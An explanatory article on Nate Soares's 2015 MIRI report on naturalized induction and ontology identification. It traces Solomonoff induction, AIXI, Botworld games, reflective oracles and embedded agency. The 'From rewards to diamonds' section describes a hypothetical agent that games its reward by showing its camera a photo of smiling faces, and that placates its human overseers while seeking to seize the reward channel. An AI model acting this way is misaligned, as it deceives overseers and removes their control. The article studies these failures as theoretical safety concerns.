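# Soares's "Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models": naturalized induction and ontology identification

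## Before 2015: agents that stand outside the world they predict

*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015) is a short technical report by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of safe artificial intelligence. It is about agents that are part of the world they reason about. An agent, in this literature, is any program that takes in observations and gives out predictions or actions. In practice, such a program runs on a machine that is among the things it observes and can break as they can. The leading mathematical theories of ideal learning instead treat the learner as separate from the world. Soares asked how to score the learning of an agent inside the world, a problem called naturalized induction. He also asked how such an agent could find the things its goals refer to in a world-model whose structure nobody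 fixed in advance, a problem called ontology identification.

Both questions grew out of older ones that do have exact statements. Ray Solomonoff posed the first of these older questions in 1964, for agents that only predict, and Marcus Hutter extended it in 2000 to agents that also act.

### Solomonoff's prediction problem

In Solomonoff's setting, the environment sends the agent one bit per turn, and the agent gives its probability that the next bit will be a 1. They interact in no other way. Soares defines the formal problem by choosing what counts as an environment, how to score a prediction, and how much weight each environment gets in the total score.

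An environment is any computer program that writes bits on a tape and never goes back to change them. Examples include a program that writes 1 forever, a program that prints the digits of π, and a simulation of the weather. The agent does not know which program it faces.

For the score, let M_t be the bit that environment M writes on turn t, and A_t the probability that agent A gave to a 1. Then

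S_M(A) = Σ_t [ M_t log A_t + (1 − M_t) log(1 − A_t) ].

One of the two terms is zero on every turn, so the agent's score for that turn is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that came. Scores are zero or negative, and closer to zero is better. Suppose the bits are 1, 1, 1 and the agent's forecasts are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. In natural logarithms it scores −0.69, −0.29 and −0.11, about −1.09 in total, while an agent that always answers 0.5 scores −2.08. If the third bit had been 0, the first agent would have scored −2.30 on that turn and −3.28 in total, much worse than the agent that always answers 0.5. A forecast of exactly 1 followed by a 0 scores negative infinity.

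The weighting decides what kind of agent wins. If only one environment counted, the best agent would be one with that environment's output already written into it, and it would have learned nothing. Solomonoff's answer was a simplicity prior: starting probabilities that halve with each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis. The idea is Ockham's razor, with a counting argument behind it. There are 2^N strings of N bits, so any particular long explanation has to share its probability with far more rivals than a short one does. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, measured length by the input that a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer able to run any program, needs in order to print the sequence. Writing ℓ(M) for the length of M in bits, the total score is

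SI(A) = Σ_M 2^(−ℓ(M)) · S_M(A).

The sum may not converge when environments run forever, so it is more useful for comparing agents than for scoring a single agent.

The ideal agent for this problem, Solomonoff induction, begins with the simplicity prior over all programs. After each bit, it discards every program that would have output a different bit and forecasts the next one by the weight of the programs that remain. Suppose there are only three programs, where "all 1s" takes 3 bits, "1, 0 repeating" takes 4 and "1, 1, 0 repeating" takes 5. Their weights are then in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. After a first 1, all three remain, and the forecast for another 1 is 5/7, or about 0.71. A second 1 eliminates the alternating program and raises the forecast to 4/5. A third 1 leaves only "all 1s".

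If the true environment is a program M among those the inductor weighs, this procedure guarantees that the inductor's total score on M never falls below −ℓ(M) · log 2, however long the sequence runs. For a 5-bit environment, that bound is about −3.5. It holds because, on each turn, the probability that the inductor gives to the actual bit is at least the share of the remaining weight that survives the observation. The product of those shares is the weight left at the end, which is never below 2^(−ℓ(M)), and the logarithm of that number is the bound. However, no computer can carry out the procedure, because no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever write its next bit.

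### Adding actions and rewards

In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter combined Solomonoff's predictor with decision theory. The agent now also sends an action each turn, and the environment is a program that takes the list of actions so far and returns the next observation. Each observation includes a number called the reward. Soares's version allows only environments in which each reward is between 0 and 1 and the rewards add up to at most 1. Agent A's score in environment M, written R_M(A), is its total reward there.

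Shane Legg and Hutter turned this into a score for agents in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

LH(A) = Σ_M 2^(−ℓ(M)) · R_M(A).

*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) explains that some weighting is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many environments of unbounded complexity and probability cannot be spread evenly over them. An environment of 3 bits has a weight of 1/8, and one of 5 bits has a weight of 1/32. Earning the full reward of 1 therefore adds 1/8 to an agent's score in the simpler environment and 1/32, a quarter as much, in the more complex one. An agent that gives up more than a quarter of the reward in the simpler environment to earn the full reward in the other ends with a lower score.

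Hutter calls the ideal agent AIXI. It starts with a simplicity prior over environments and rules out those that contradict its history of actions, observations and rewards. It then uses the remaining environments to calculate the expected total reward of each possible course of action over a fixed number of future turns. It takes the first action of the best course and repeats the process after the next observation. The fixed horizon is an acknowledged flaw. Soares describes a button that, when pressed, makes AIXI lose 1 reward immediately, gain 10 at the last turn it can foresee, and lose 100 one turn later. AIXI keeps pressing the button even after learning exactly how it works.

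Hutter thought the theory was close to complete. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), he called AIXI the most intelligent agent by the measure above and reported that a computable approximation had learned to play TicTacToe, Pacman and Kuhn poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. He also described AIXI as "embedded" in its environment, meaning only that the two exchange signals. He called the question of how an AIXI with a body might behave in human society "essentially unexplored terrain".

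One weakness internal to the measure was that a program's length depends on the machine that runs it. Legg and Hutter replied in *Universal Intelligence* that changing the machine shifts all complexities by at most a constant, which is small for reasonable machines. But adding a constant to the exponent multiplies the weight by a factor, and nothing in the mathematics requires a reasonable machine. If a machine gave the 5-bit environment above a 1-bit code and the 3-bit one a 10-bit code, the ranking of the two agents would flip, with scores of 0.5 and 0.001. Bill Hibbard concluded more generally in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that whoever picks the machine can make any agent's score depend almost entirely on its performance in a single environment of their choosing. Hibbard also reports Legg and Hutter's suggestion to use the universal machine with the fewest states.

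### Doubts about the dividing wall

The other objections concerned the wall between agent and environment, and what an agent behind it could want.

AIXI maximizes reward, which arrives through its input channel, so its goal keeps its meaning whatever the agent comes to believe about physics. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, found this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. But a goal about the world can lose its meaning when the agent's model changes. Suppose an agent with a classical model of physics must keep a region at a certain temperature, which it represents as the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are no longer basic objects, its goal may refer to nothing in the new model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

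De Blanc proposed translating the old utility function into the new model. He considered models with finitely many hidden states, in which each action moves the world between states with certain probabilities and each state produces certain observations. A map φ sends every state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one, and the new state's utility is the expected value of the old utility function under that distribution. To choose φ, de Blanc paired it with a second map in the opposite direction and asked that each model be able to simulate the other. Translating a state into the other model, applying an action there and translating back should give the same result as applying the action in the first model. The observations should match as well. A program searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch, calculated using Kullback-Leibler divergence,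 a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

In the worked example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither, and it wants to be at the right end. Then it learns that there are five cells. The best of ten runs of the search matched the new ends to the old ends, the new second cell to the old second and the new fourth to the old third, and split the new middle cell almost evenly between the two old inner cells. The right end kept its utility of 1 and every other cell got 0, as desired. This goal was easy to translate, however. If the agent had wanted to be in the second cell, the translated goal would have given about half credit for the middle cell. Mapping the new middle cell to the old model and back returns the same cell with a probability of only about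 0.28. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said that it does not scale to large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors never change, so it keeps Hutter's fixed separation between agent and environment.

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring took the wall down. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, did so in two steps. They first moved the agent's code and memory into the environment: each turn the agent proposes its own next version, and the environment returns the version that will actually run, which may be different. An outside computer of unlimited power still does the agent's thinking. In the second step they removed that computer too and let the environment, written ρ, compute the agent. With h for the sequence of the agent's past states and π for its next state, the value of a history becomes

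V(h) = Σ_π ρ(π | h) · [ γ · u(hπ) + V(hπ) ],

where u is the utility of the lengthened history and γ the weight of the current turn. No separate term for the agent's action remains, because what the agent does is one of the things that ρ computes. The only free choice is the initial program, up to some maximum length, and the best agent is the program with the highest value.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by fixed local rules. The designer fills in one square of the grid and doesn't intervene afterward. Utility is 1 for as long as a certain pattern, the agent's "heart", survives, and moving patterns from outside the square may destroy it. A good initial design would have to detect and avoid them, and might move off its original cells entirely in doing so. The framework also implies that no agent can do at least as well as every other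 agent in every environment, if environments can inspect an agent's code. For every agent, there is then an environment that gives it no reward and gives all other agents full reward.

The definition takes as given a distribution, ρ, that already sums up what the designers know about the universe, but it doesn't say where ρ comes from. Orseau and Ring write that "we greatly lack insight into ρ". For that reason, Soares judged that the definition sheds little light on how an embedded agent should learn. Orseau and Ring also avoid self-reference by ranking initial programs from outside, and they leave open how the winning program reasons about itself. Benja Fallenstein and Soares took up that question in May 2014. According to their abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2014), naive ways of letting a logical agent reason about its own future versions can allow it to put off an important task forever.

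Rob Bensinger examined the separation between agent and world as a problem about belief in a series of LessWrong posts that began in December 2013. He calls an agent Cartesian if it treats itself as separate from the physical world and connected to it only by fixed channels, much as Descartes separated mind from body. Solomonoff induction is the standard example. In *Naturalized Induction*, Bensinger defines a naturalized reasoner as one that would treat itself, its data and its hypotheses as reducible to the physical things it believes in. Such a reasoner needs bridging hypotheses, which are rules that link a description of the physical world to what the reasoner observes and does.

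One of the posts follows an imaginary agent, Cai, that sees a sequence of colours and supposes that it lives on a grid of black, white and grey tiles. Two theories fit its data. The first has complicated laws for how tiles change and a simple bridge, the rule for which tile looks like which colour. The second has simple laws but a more complicated bridge, in which grey tiles to the north look black. The theories predict different futures, so Cai's prior has to weigh complexity in the bridge against complexity in the physics. If the penalty for complex bridges is too small, an absurd world can explain any data, and if it is too large, the agent will conclude that the world is built out of its own sensations.

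The best-known case from the series is the anvil problem, in which an AIXI with a physical body might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happens, since it expects observations to continue. AIXI can represent an end to its observations, because Solomonoff's class contains programs that write some bits and then stop. But the agent has never seen its observations stop, and a program that ends at one particular moment usually needs extra bits to specify when. One reply is that the agent could learn what its hardware does from a camera pointed at its own body. It might well learn to predict the camera image, but none of its hypotheses would identify the computer in the image as the one making the predictions.

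In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (2014), Bensinger grants that a permanent line between physical and bridging hypotheses is risky, since a rule that suits one kind of brain may fail once the agent adds new hardware. He concludes that the line has to stay for now, because an agent that cannot connect its data to its beliefs never updates them. Updateless decision theory may be an exception, since it picks a whole policy in advance and does not revise beliefs along the way, but Bensinger did not claim to understand it well enough to judge. The series gives no formal language for bridge hypotheses and no prior over them.

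In 2014, Soares turned the complaint into a game that a computer could run. It takes place in Botworld, a simulated grid whose robots carry their own programs in readable registers. One robot, Rob, holds cargo worth $1, and another, Omega, holds cargo worth $100. Omega will trade only if the first eight registers of Rob's machine contain a simple program that visibly commits Rob to dropping its cargo on the next turn. A short hand-written program wins the $100, but AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, never does, however many times it replays the game. AIXItl controls what goes into Rob's output register but cannot choose what the other registers hold.

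Omega's rule does not single out AIXItl, so the loss is not just the result of a game rigged against one player. The same trouble arises in a second game, where nobody reads any code. Omega measures Rob's temperature and withdraws its cooperation if heavy computation has warmed the machine. Rob would earn 2 by staying cool and earns 1 otherwise, but AIXItl runs through a vast number of programs every turn, so it cannot stay cool. An AIXItl outside the grid could write a winning program for Rob, so the failure comes from placing the agent inside. If the AIXItl inside the grid had its output wired to its own registers, it could meet Omega's demand, but it would then no longer be AIXItl, and the theorems about AIXItl would not cover whatever it turned itself into. Soares left two repairs open: a variant of AIXI that wins such games, and a version of the Legg-Hutter measure that applies to a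 player whose code is on the board.

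## January 2015: what the report asked for

On 22 January 2015, MIRI released the eight-page report as number 2015-3 in its technical series. In it, Soares asked what a measure like Legg and Hutter's would need if the agent were inside the world. MIRI described it in the announcement, *New report*, as the fifth of six reports on the institute's research agenda. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out that agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, originally titled *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*.

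The agenda explains why MIRI wanted formal problems. Soares and Fallenstein did not think that testing alone could justify high confidence in a system more intelligent than its designers. They cite a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, to produce an oscillating circuit. The winning design used tracks on the circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The algorithm would never have found this design in a simulation that included only the parts that seemed relevant. A smarter system could find stranger solutions that its tests didn't cover, and a mistake could be catastrophic.

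Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted a precise statement of the problem a system is supposed to solve, and an explanation of why the system solves it. The explanation has to wait until someone builds the system, but work on the statement could start immediately. They use chess as an example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of possible continuations. The full tree is far too large to build, but without the idea of one it would be hard to explain why a practical program's shortcuts work. The comparison makes the project look a little easier than it is, since chess has rules that fix the board, the legal moves and the winner, and an agent inside the world has no such rules. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that applications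 have often come before theory, but they argue that where mistakes can kill people, certain insights have to come before applications.

The two problems in the report's title are induction, or how an agent can learn about the universe that computes it, and interaction, or how the agent can achieve complex goals in that universe. Ontology identification is the last step in specifying the interaction problem, because scoring an agent on its goals requires finding the things that the goals mention. The agenda's section on realistic world-models has naturalized induction and ontology identification as its two technical problems, so it is easy to mistake ontology identification for the second problem in the report's title.

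### Three open questions about learning

Bensinger's *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013) had already called naturalized induction an open problem. Soares tried to give it the same three parts as Solomonoff's induction problem (a set of environments, a score in each and a weight for each), but he could not specify any of them.

Solomonoff scored predictors against every program. Almost no program contains a given algorithm, so it would be strange to score an embedded learner against all of them. One could keep only the programs that embed the learner, but nobody had a good definition of "embed". Requiring the learner's code to appear in the program letter for letter is too strict, because it excludes a simulation of physics in which some simulated transistors run the code. It is too loose to require only that the program's successive states match the learner's under some mapping. A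 program that merely counts enters a new state at every step, and one can pair those states with the steps of any computation. Soares and Fallenstein met the same difficulty with copies of an agent. They ask whether a program in another language is still a copy, and whether one that behaves the same only 98% of the time counts.

The set must also contain the real universe. A learner meant to outdo its programmers at science should not depend on their physics being right. The Standard Model, the current theory of particles and forces, seems computable to any finite precision, which suggests that computer programs are enough, but reality once looked Newtonian. Soares asks what set "definitely contains reality". Probably no useful set comes with that guarantee, so his demand works better as a warning against building today's physics into the definition.

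Scoring becomes difficult once the learner can change what it will see. Suppose a learner's camera delivers one random bit per turn, like a fair coin toss. Under the logarithmic score, even the best learner loses about 0.69 per turn. If it covers the lens, every later bit is 0, and it can forecast them all with almost no loss. Solomonoff's agent cannot do this, because its forecasts do not affect the bits. Soares asks whether an embedded learner should get credit for making its environment easier to predict, or for building new sensors, which may make its observations harder to predict. The environment can also change the learner. If heat flips a bit in the memory that holds a forecast, it is unclear whether to score the forecast that the program computed or the one now in memory.

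Soares says about the weights only that a simplicity distribution over possible realities may be hard to define. The old rule, which weights programs by length alone, can go wrong. For example, a very short program can run all other programs, a few steps of each at a time. It embeds every learner somewhere, so the old rule would give it a large share of the weight. But a learner that knew it was inside this program would have almost no idea what to expect next. A better rule would presumably also count the bits needed to locate the learner within the program. This is close to Cai's problem in Bensinger's series, where a complicated bridge had to be weighed against complicated physics.

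Soares expected any answers to be impractical and almost certainly uncomputable, as Solomonoff induction is. He wanted them as a standard for judging practical programs, and he hoped they would clarify how a reasoner's own existence should affect its beliefs.

### An inductor that rules out its own universe

Ideal Solomonoff induction succeeds because it is larger than its environment. It weighs every program, including, by assumption, the true one. A machine that is part of the universe cannot do that. It could instead consider only programs below a certain length and run each for a limited number of steps between turns, but Soares argues that such an inductor would assign zero probability to its own existence.

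For example, there are about a million programs of under 20 bits. If each may run for 1,000 steps, the inductor may need about a billion steps per turn. The universe that computes the inductor has to carry out those steps too, so it runs for about a billion steps between turns, and the limit rules it out from the start. Raising the limit doesn't help, because an inductor that allows each program a billion steps may need a million billion.

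The inductor may still predict well, because the excluded programs are those that compute the whole universe, including the inductor. A much quicker program might output the same observations. If the inductor's camera faces a lamp that blinks on and off, a tiny program can predict every bit correctly, and Solomonoff's score depends only on those predictions. The exclusion is a problem when the observations depend on the heavy computation itself. If the lamp came on only when the inductor's billion steps ended in an even number, there might be no program within the limits that could predict it. The argument also assumes that the inductor actually runs its candidate programs, so it doesn't apply to a learner that estimates their output with less computation.

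Soares had conceded much of this a year earlier, in the comments under his post about AIXI and Botworld, *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*. He wrote that Solomonoff induction inside a universe can never give a perfect model but can give one of the best computable approximations. He accepted the rule for updating on evidence and doubted only whether the prior was the right one. In the report he goes further and concludes that embedded agents must reason about environments they cannot compute. Doing so would require a theory of logical uncertainty, and no satisfactory one existed.

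Several commenters on the 2014 post thought that AIXI, at least, did not have the problem. Its hypotheses include every computable environment. If our universe is computable, one of those hypotheses is a simulation of it, including a robot that runs a close approximation of AIXI, and the evidence should eventually favour that hypothesis. One commenter added that if humans could learn facts about the observable universe that Solomonoff induction could not, human learning would seem to be uncomputable. Another pointed to hypotheses in which the agent's actions affect the simulated world only up to a certain turn, after which the actions of a successor, a machine inside that world, take their place. An AIXI that believed such a hypothesis would have a reason to look after the successor.

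Part of the reply was that the successor must be computable, so it cannot be AIXI, which is uncomputable. More importantly, AIXI's formula assumes that AIXI will choose every future action by maximizing expected reward. It averages over what the environment might send back, but not over how the environment might change the way the agent chooses. Even if the simulated physics is accurate, the agent's action enters the simulation from outside at every step. If an anvil destroys the simulated robot, the calculation still includes later choices by the agent. The commenter who had defended AIXI at greatest length eventually located the "Cartesian boundary" in this assumption about planning.

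A hypothesis about a successor helps AIXI to modify itself only if that hypothesis already has a high probability before any modification, and an agent that damages itself to find out what happens may not get another try. Both sides agreed that this last difficulty is not specific to AIXI, since no agent does well in every environment where mistakes are permanent. The objection therefore succeeds for prediction but not for planning. Hutter later returned to the subject in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025), which set out to discuss the commonly asserted failures rigorously.

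### The Heating Up game

For agents that act, Soares turned his 2014 game about waste heat into a one-player puzzle. A box holds ten prizes and allows each agent one. Action P takes a single prize. Action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, but it requires the agent to reverse a hash, which means finding an input that produces a given scrambled output. This takes an enormous amount of computation. The box also has a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. The agent gets 1 for P and 10 for X if it stays cool, and 0 for either if it overheats.

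No Legg-Hutter environment captures this game, because such an environment receives only a list of actions from the agent. If one agent outputs P immediately and another tries a billion inputs to the hash, gives up and then outputs P, their actions are identical, so every Legg-Hutter environment rewards them equally. In the Heating Up game, the first agent earns 1 and the second, if it has overheated, earns 0. Similarly, X earns 10 for an agent that already has the answer in memory but may earn nothing for one that has to search for it. The size of the rewards is not an obstacle, since one could divide them all by ten.

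Counting heat as one of the agent's outputs does not solve the problem, because the Legg-Hutter setting allows any combination of outputs. The agent could search through a billion inputs and still send the environment a low temperature with its action. To prevent this, the definition would have to specify how much heat each computation produces on the agent's hardware, which brings back the question of how an environment embeds an agent. Giving the agent a heat sensor does not solve the problem either. A flexible agent might learn from the sensor to compute less, but AIXItl could not, as in the 2014 game.

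One commenter on the 2014 version objected that humans cannot stop their brains from emitting heat either. Another answered that a person could sit in a bath of ice water or take a sedative. Soares replied that an ideal artificial agent should be able to win the game whether or not humans can. Legg-Hutter scores don't measure how well an agent would play this game, because they come from environments where heat has no effect.

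To score an agent in this game, one has to know what it "could have done", such as whether any program on that hardware could have found X without overheating. Such questions have a clear meaning in Hutter's setting, because one can run the environment again on a different list of actions. But a deterministic agent inside a deterministic world does exactly one thing. Suppose that its program outputs P and we ask what X would have earned. We can change the output and leave the program alone, but then we are imagining a program that outputs something it doesn't output. Or we can substitute a program that immediately prints the right answer to the hash. That program stays cool and earns 10, but only because we gave it the answer, which the original agent had no way of finding with so little computation.

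Soares and Fallenstein give another example, in which an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a perfect copy of itself. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If we change one player's move and hold the other's fixed, defecting always gains 1. But the copies run the same program and must make the same move, so the only possible results are 2 each or 1 each, and cooperating is better. Under a good theory of "could have done", changing the agent's move would also change the copy's, and changing the action in the Heating Up game would also change the heat. Soares and Fallenstein had no such theory and list it among the agenda's open problems.

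### From rewards to diamonds

Soares shared de Blanc's objection that a reward is only a proxy for what designers want. This objection would apply even if agent and environment really were separate. An agent might, for example, receive a video stream as input and a positive reward only when smiling human faces are on the screen. If it had a high Legg-Hutter score, it would very likely put a photograph of smiling people in front of the camera and keep it there.

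Suppose the agent gets 0.01 for each of 100 turns with smiling faces in view. If it puts up the photograph on the first turn, it collects 0.99. If it spends 50 turns making real people happy and they smile from then on, it collects 0.50. By definition, the measure gives the photograph the higher score, and it would give both plans the same score if they took equally long. It is less certain that a particular agent would take over its camera, because the measure adds up rewards over many environments, and an agent with a high total may still do poorly in this one.

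Soares did not think it would help to have humans hand out the rewards, either. They could punish the agent whenever they caught it trying to control the reward channel, and it might stop for a time. But once its leading hypotheses all implied that the humans controlled the channel, it would keep them satisfied while it looked for a way to take over. Sensors that are hard to fool make cheating more difficult but still possible. An agent that maximizes reward achieves the intended goal only if that is the easiest way to get the reward, and the radio in Bird and Layzell's experiment shows how hard it is for designers to foresee the easiest way.

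Every agent has to decide on the basis of its observations, so its designers could try to choose a better function from observations to rewards. Such a function may exist in principle, but for a goal about the world, it would have to infer from the observations what the world is probably like and then find the valuable things in it, which would move most of the difficulty of building the agent into the reward function.

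Soares concluded that the score should depend on what happens in the environment. To see what that involves, he chose the goal of making diamond, which raises no philosophical questions about human values. An agent's score is the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms, integrated over time. A thousand such atoms that last for ten seconds add 10,000 atom-seconds to the score.

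In Hutter's framework, a Turing machine and a history of observations and actions specify what happens in the environment. The machine consists of rules for reading and writing symbols, none of which is labelled "carbon". If the program keeps a list of particles with their types and positions, someone who understood the format could search it for carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. Another program might store the values of fields at points in space and have no list of particles. A third might predict the agent's observations correctly by a shortcut that never represents atoms, like the quick program that forecasts the blinking lamp, so there would be nothing in it to count. Soares finds it intuitively plausible that any detailed model of a world with diamonds in it has some part that roughly corresponds to atoms. He offers no proof, and the intuition covers only detailed models.

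Even in a detailed model, the match is inexact if the physics is quantum mechanical. The score requires separate atoms, with each pair either bonded or not. A quantum model has a state that assigns amplitudes, numbers used to calculate probabilities, to many possible arrangements. The electrons in a covalent bond are spread over both atoms, and there is no exact moment at which a bond forms or breaks. The state may also combine an arrangement in which the atoms are bonded with one in which they are not, and the original goal does not settle whether that counts as diamond, half as much diamond or none. Soares compares this to finding water in a model made of atoms, where something certainly corresponds to water but the correspondence may be convoluted and full of edge cases. De Blanc's maps between models were a preliminary attempt at the problem, and Soares considered the problem still open.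 Soares and Fallenstein also ask which types of world-model would allow anyone to find the atoms at all.

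## 2015 to 2026: agents that can include themselves in their models

Even a predictor with unlimited computing power has trouble with a world that contains an equally powerful predictor. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, illustrate this with Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match while the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs that can read each other's code. If each runs the other to predict its choice, neither ever finishes, because the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on. No other method of prediction could work for both players either, because if the first were certain to make a particular choice, the second would choose the opposite, and the first would then do better to switch.

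### Oracles that answer questions about their own users

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that gives programs answers they could not compute themselves. A halting oracle, for example, determines whether an ordinary program will ever stop, but it doesn't help the two players because it covers only programs that have no such oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues defined a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle. A question consists of a program, which may flip coins, and a probability p. The oracle returns 1 if the program's probability of outputting 1 is above p, and 0 if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

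That last rule prevents contradictions. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability above 0.5, then outputs 0 if the oracle returns 1 and 1 if it returns 0. If the oracle always returned 1, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always returning 0 fails in the same way. But if the oracle returns 1 half of the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 0.5, and the rule permits any answer. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle follows the rule for all programs at once.

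An agent can use this oracle to choose between two actions with a single question. Suppose the expected utility is 0.8 for action 0 and 0.6 for action 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.6 − 0.8 + 1)/2, or 0.4, and asks the oracle whether that probability is above 0.5. The oracle returns 0, so the agent takes action 0. The utilities may depend on other agents that ask similar questions, but no agent has to simulate another. When several such agents interact, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. In Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle.

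Other agents are now an ordinary part of the environment. However, the agent still evaluates an action by changing only its own output, so it defects against a perfect copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma. Soares's Heating Up game also requires comparing two methods of computing the same action, which the agent cannot do.

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, applied the device to induction. Their hypotheses are programs that read the bits so far and output the next one, and they may consult the oracle. Some of these programs run forever without an output, so the inductor replaces each program with one that always outputs a bit. The replacement queries the oracle on whether the probability of a 1 is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. After each answer, it flips a coin to decide whether to stop and output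 that answer as its bit. The resulting inductor is itself an oracle program, so its hypotheses can describe worlds that contain it. Its forecasts converge to the true probabilities in any environment that an oracle program can compute. One such environment runs the inductor and outputs whichever bit the inductor assigns the lower probability. In that environment, the inductor's forecast settles at 0.5, which is the true probability of each bit.

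Reflective oracles remove one of Soares's difficulties for an ideal learner. The set of environments can include every program that can call the oracle, so nobody has to define which ones embed the learner. But the inductor only predicts, so the result doesn't settle how to score a learner that covers its camera. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor also acknowledged that reflective oracles don't exist in the real world, and that real systems will have to be uncertain about mathematical facts when they predict each other.

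### A grain of truth

Game theorists had faced a similar problem. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players who repeat a game and learn by Bayes' rule come close to a Nash equilibrium if each player's prior gives some probability to the others' actual strategies. Such a prior is said to contain a grain of truth. The condition is hard to meet because the best reply to strategies in a given class often lies outside that class. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, one class that does contain its own best replies consists of strategies that cooperate until a fixed turn, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. It no longer contains them all if we add tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.

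In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) used reflective oracles to construct a far larger class, which contains every computable strategy and the best replies to beliefs about the class. They also showed that one reflective oracle is limit computable, which means that an ordinary program can produce guesses that converge to its answers, although nobody can tell when a guess is close enough. Leike and Hutter (2015) had proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is not limit computable, though a nearly optimal version of it is.

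A grain of truth does not guarantee good decisions. If some mistakes are permanent, a Bayesian agent may avoid an action forever and never learn that it was safe. Leike and colleagues therefore turned to Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. If all the agents in an unknown computable environment do this, they approach a Nash equilibrium. But this guarantee compares an agent only with the best it could still do from its current position. An agent can meet that standard after destroying something irreplaceable while exploring, as long as it makes the best of what is left, so the result does not rule out an agent dropping an anvil on its own computer.

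An agent with a reflective oracle is never uncertain about what its hypotheses imply. A real reasoner may know how to compute the millionth digit of π but lack the time to do it, and so give each possible digit a probability of one in ten. Standard probability theory can't represent this logical uncertainty, because it assumes that a reasoner knows all the consequences of its beliefs. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant, Soares and three colleagues proposed logical induction as a remedy. Probability theory normally requires that no series of bets can guarantee the reasoner a loss. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain in *Embedded Agency* that one idea behind logical induction is to require this only for bets that rest on quickly computable facts. They call logical induction an early attempt at a counterpart to Solomonoff induction that includes mathematical uncertainty. Because it concerns beliefs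 about mathematics, it doesn't provide a way to weigh hypotheses about the reasoner's own place in the physical world.

### "Embedded Agency"

Abram Demski and Garrabrant first published their survey in 2018 as a series of illustrated posts. It contrasts two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game that he sees only on a screen and affects only through a controller, and he can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no fixed channels to it, is smaller than it, is made of the same material and can alter herself.

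Demski and Garrabrant divide Emmy's difficulties into four connected problems:

- Decision theory asks how she can choose when her choice is just another fact about the world.
- Embedded world-models are models of a world larger than the agent that holds them.
- Robust delegation is the problem of building a more capable successor that can be trusted.
- Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against it.

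Naturalized induction and ontological crises both come under embedded world-models, while Soares's question about what an agent "could have done" belongs to decision theory. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty of that question with a problem Fallenstein described in 2013. An agent that knows its own code can take either $5 or $10. It searches for proofs about what each choice would earn, takes the $5 if it can prove that this earns more, and otherwise takes the $10. If it found a proof of the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0", it would take the $5. The first half of the statement would then be true, and so would the second, because logic counts an "if" statement with a false condition as true. The agent can therefore prove that if the statement has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem (1955), any statement for which this can be proved has a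 proof itself, so an agent that searches for long enough finds the proof and takes the $5.

In a footnote to *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant recommend Soares's report as a general discussion of agents that are larger than their environment. In their conclusion, they call their research directions "largely a refactoring" of Soares and Fallenstein's agenda, which already contained both of the report's technical problems. But they cite Bensinger and Caspar Oesterheld on naturalized induction, and de Blanc on ontological crises. In the work on reflective oracles, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano cite the agenda but not the report, while the paper on reflective induction, which Soares co-wrote, cites the report. Nearly all of these people worked at MIRI, so the citations are better evidence of a shared list of problems than of any separate influence of the report.

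Demski and Garrabrant also answer the complaint that nobody could ever run an ideal like AIXI. They compare it to a programmer's complaint about a theorist's abstract model, and they side with the theorist because a model can explain something without being practical. They object instead that AIXI is the wrong kind of ideal. It succeeds by being much larger than any environment it considers, which removes the difficulty they want to understand. A good approximation of AIXI would not be enough, because an embedded agent has to solve several problems that AIXI doesn't face. They add that agents with reflective oracles partly share this defect because they also need unlimited computing power.

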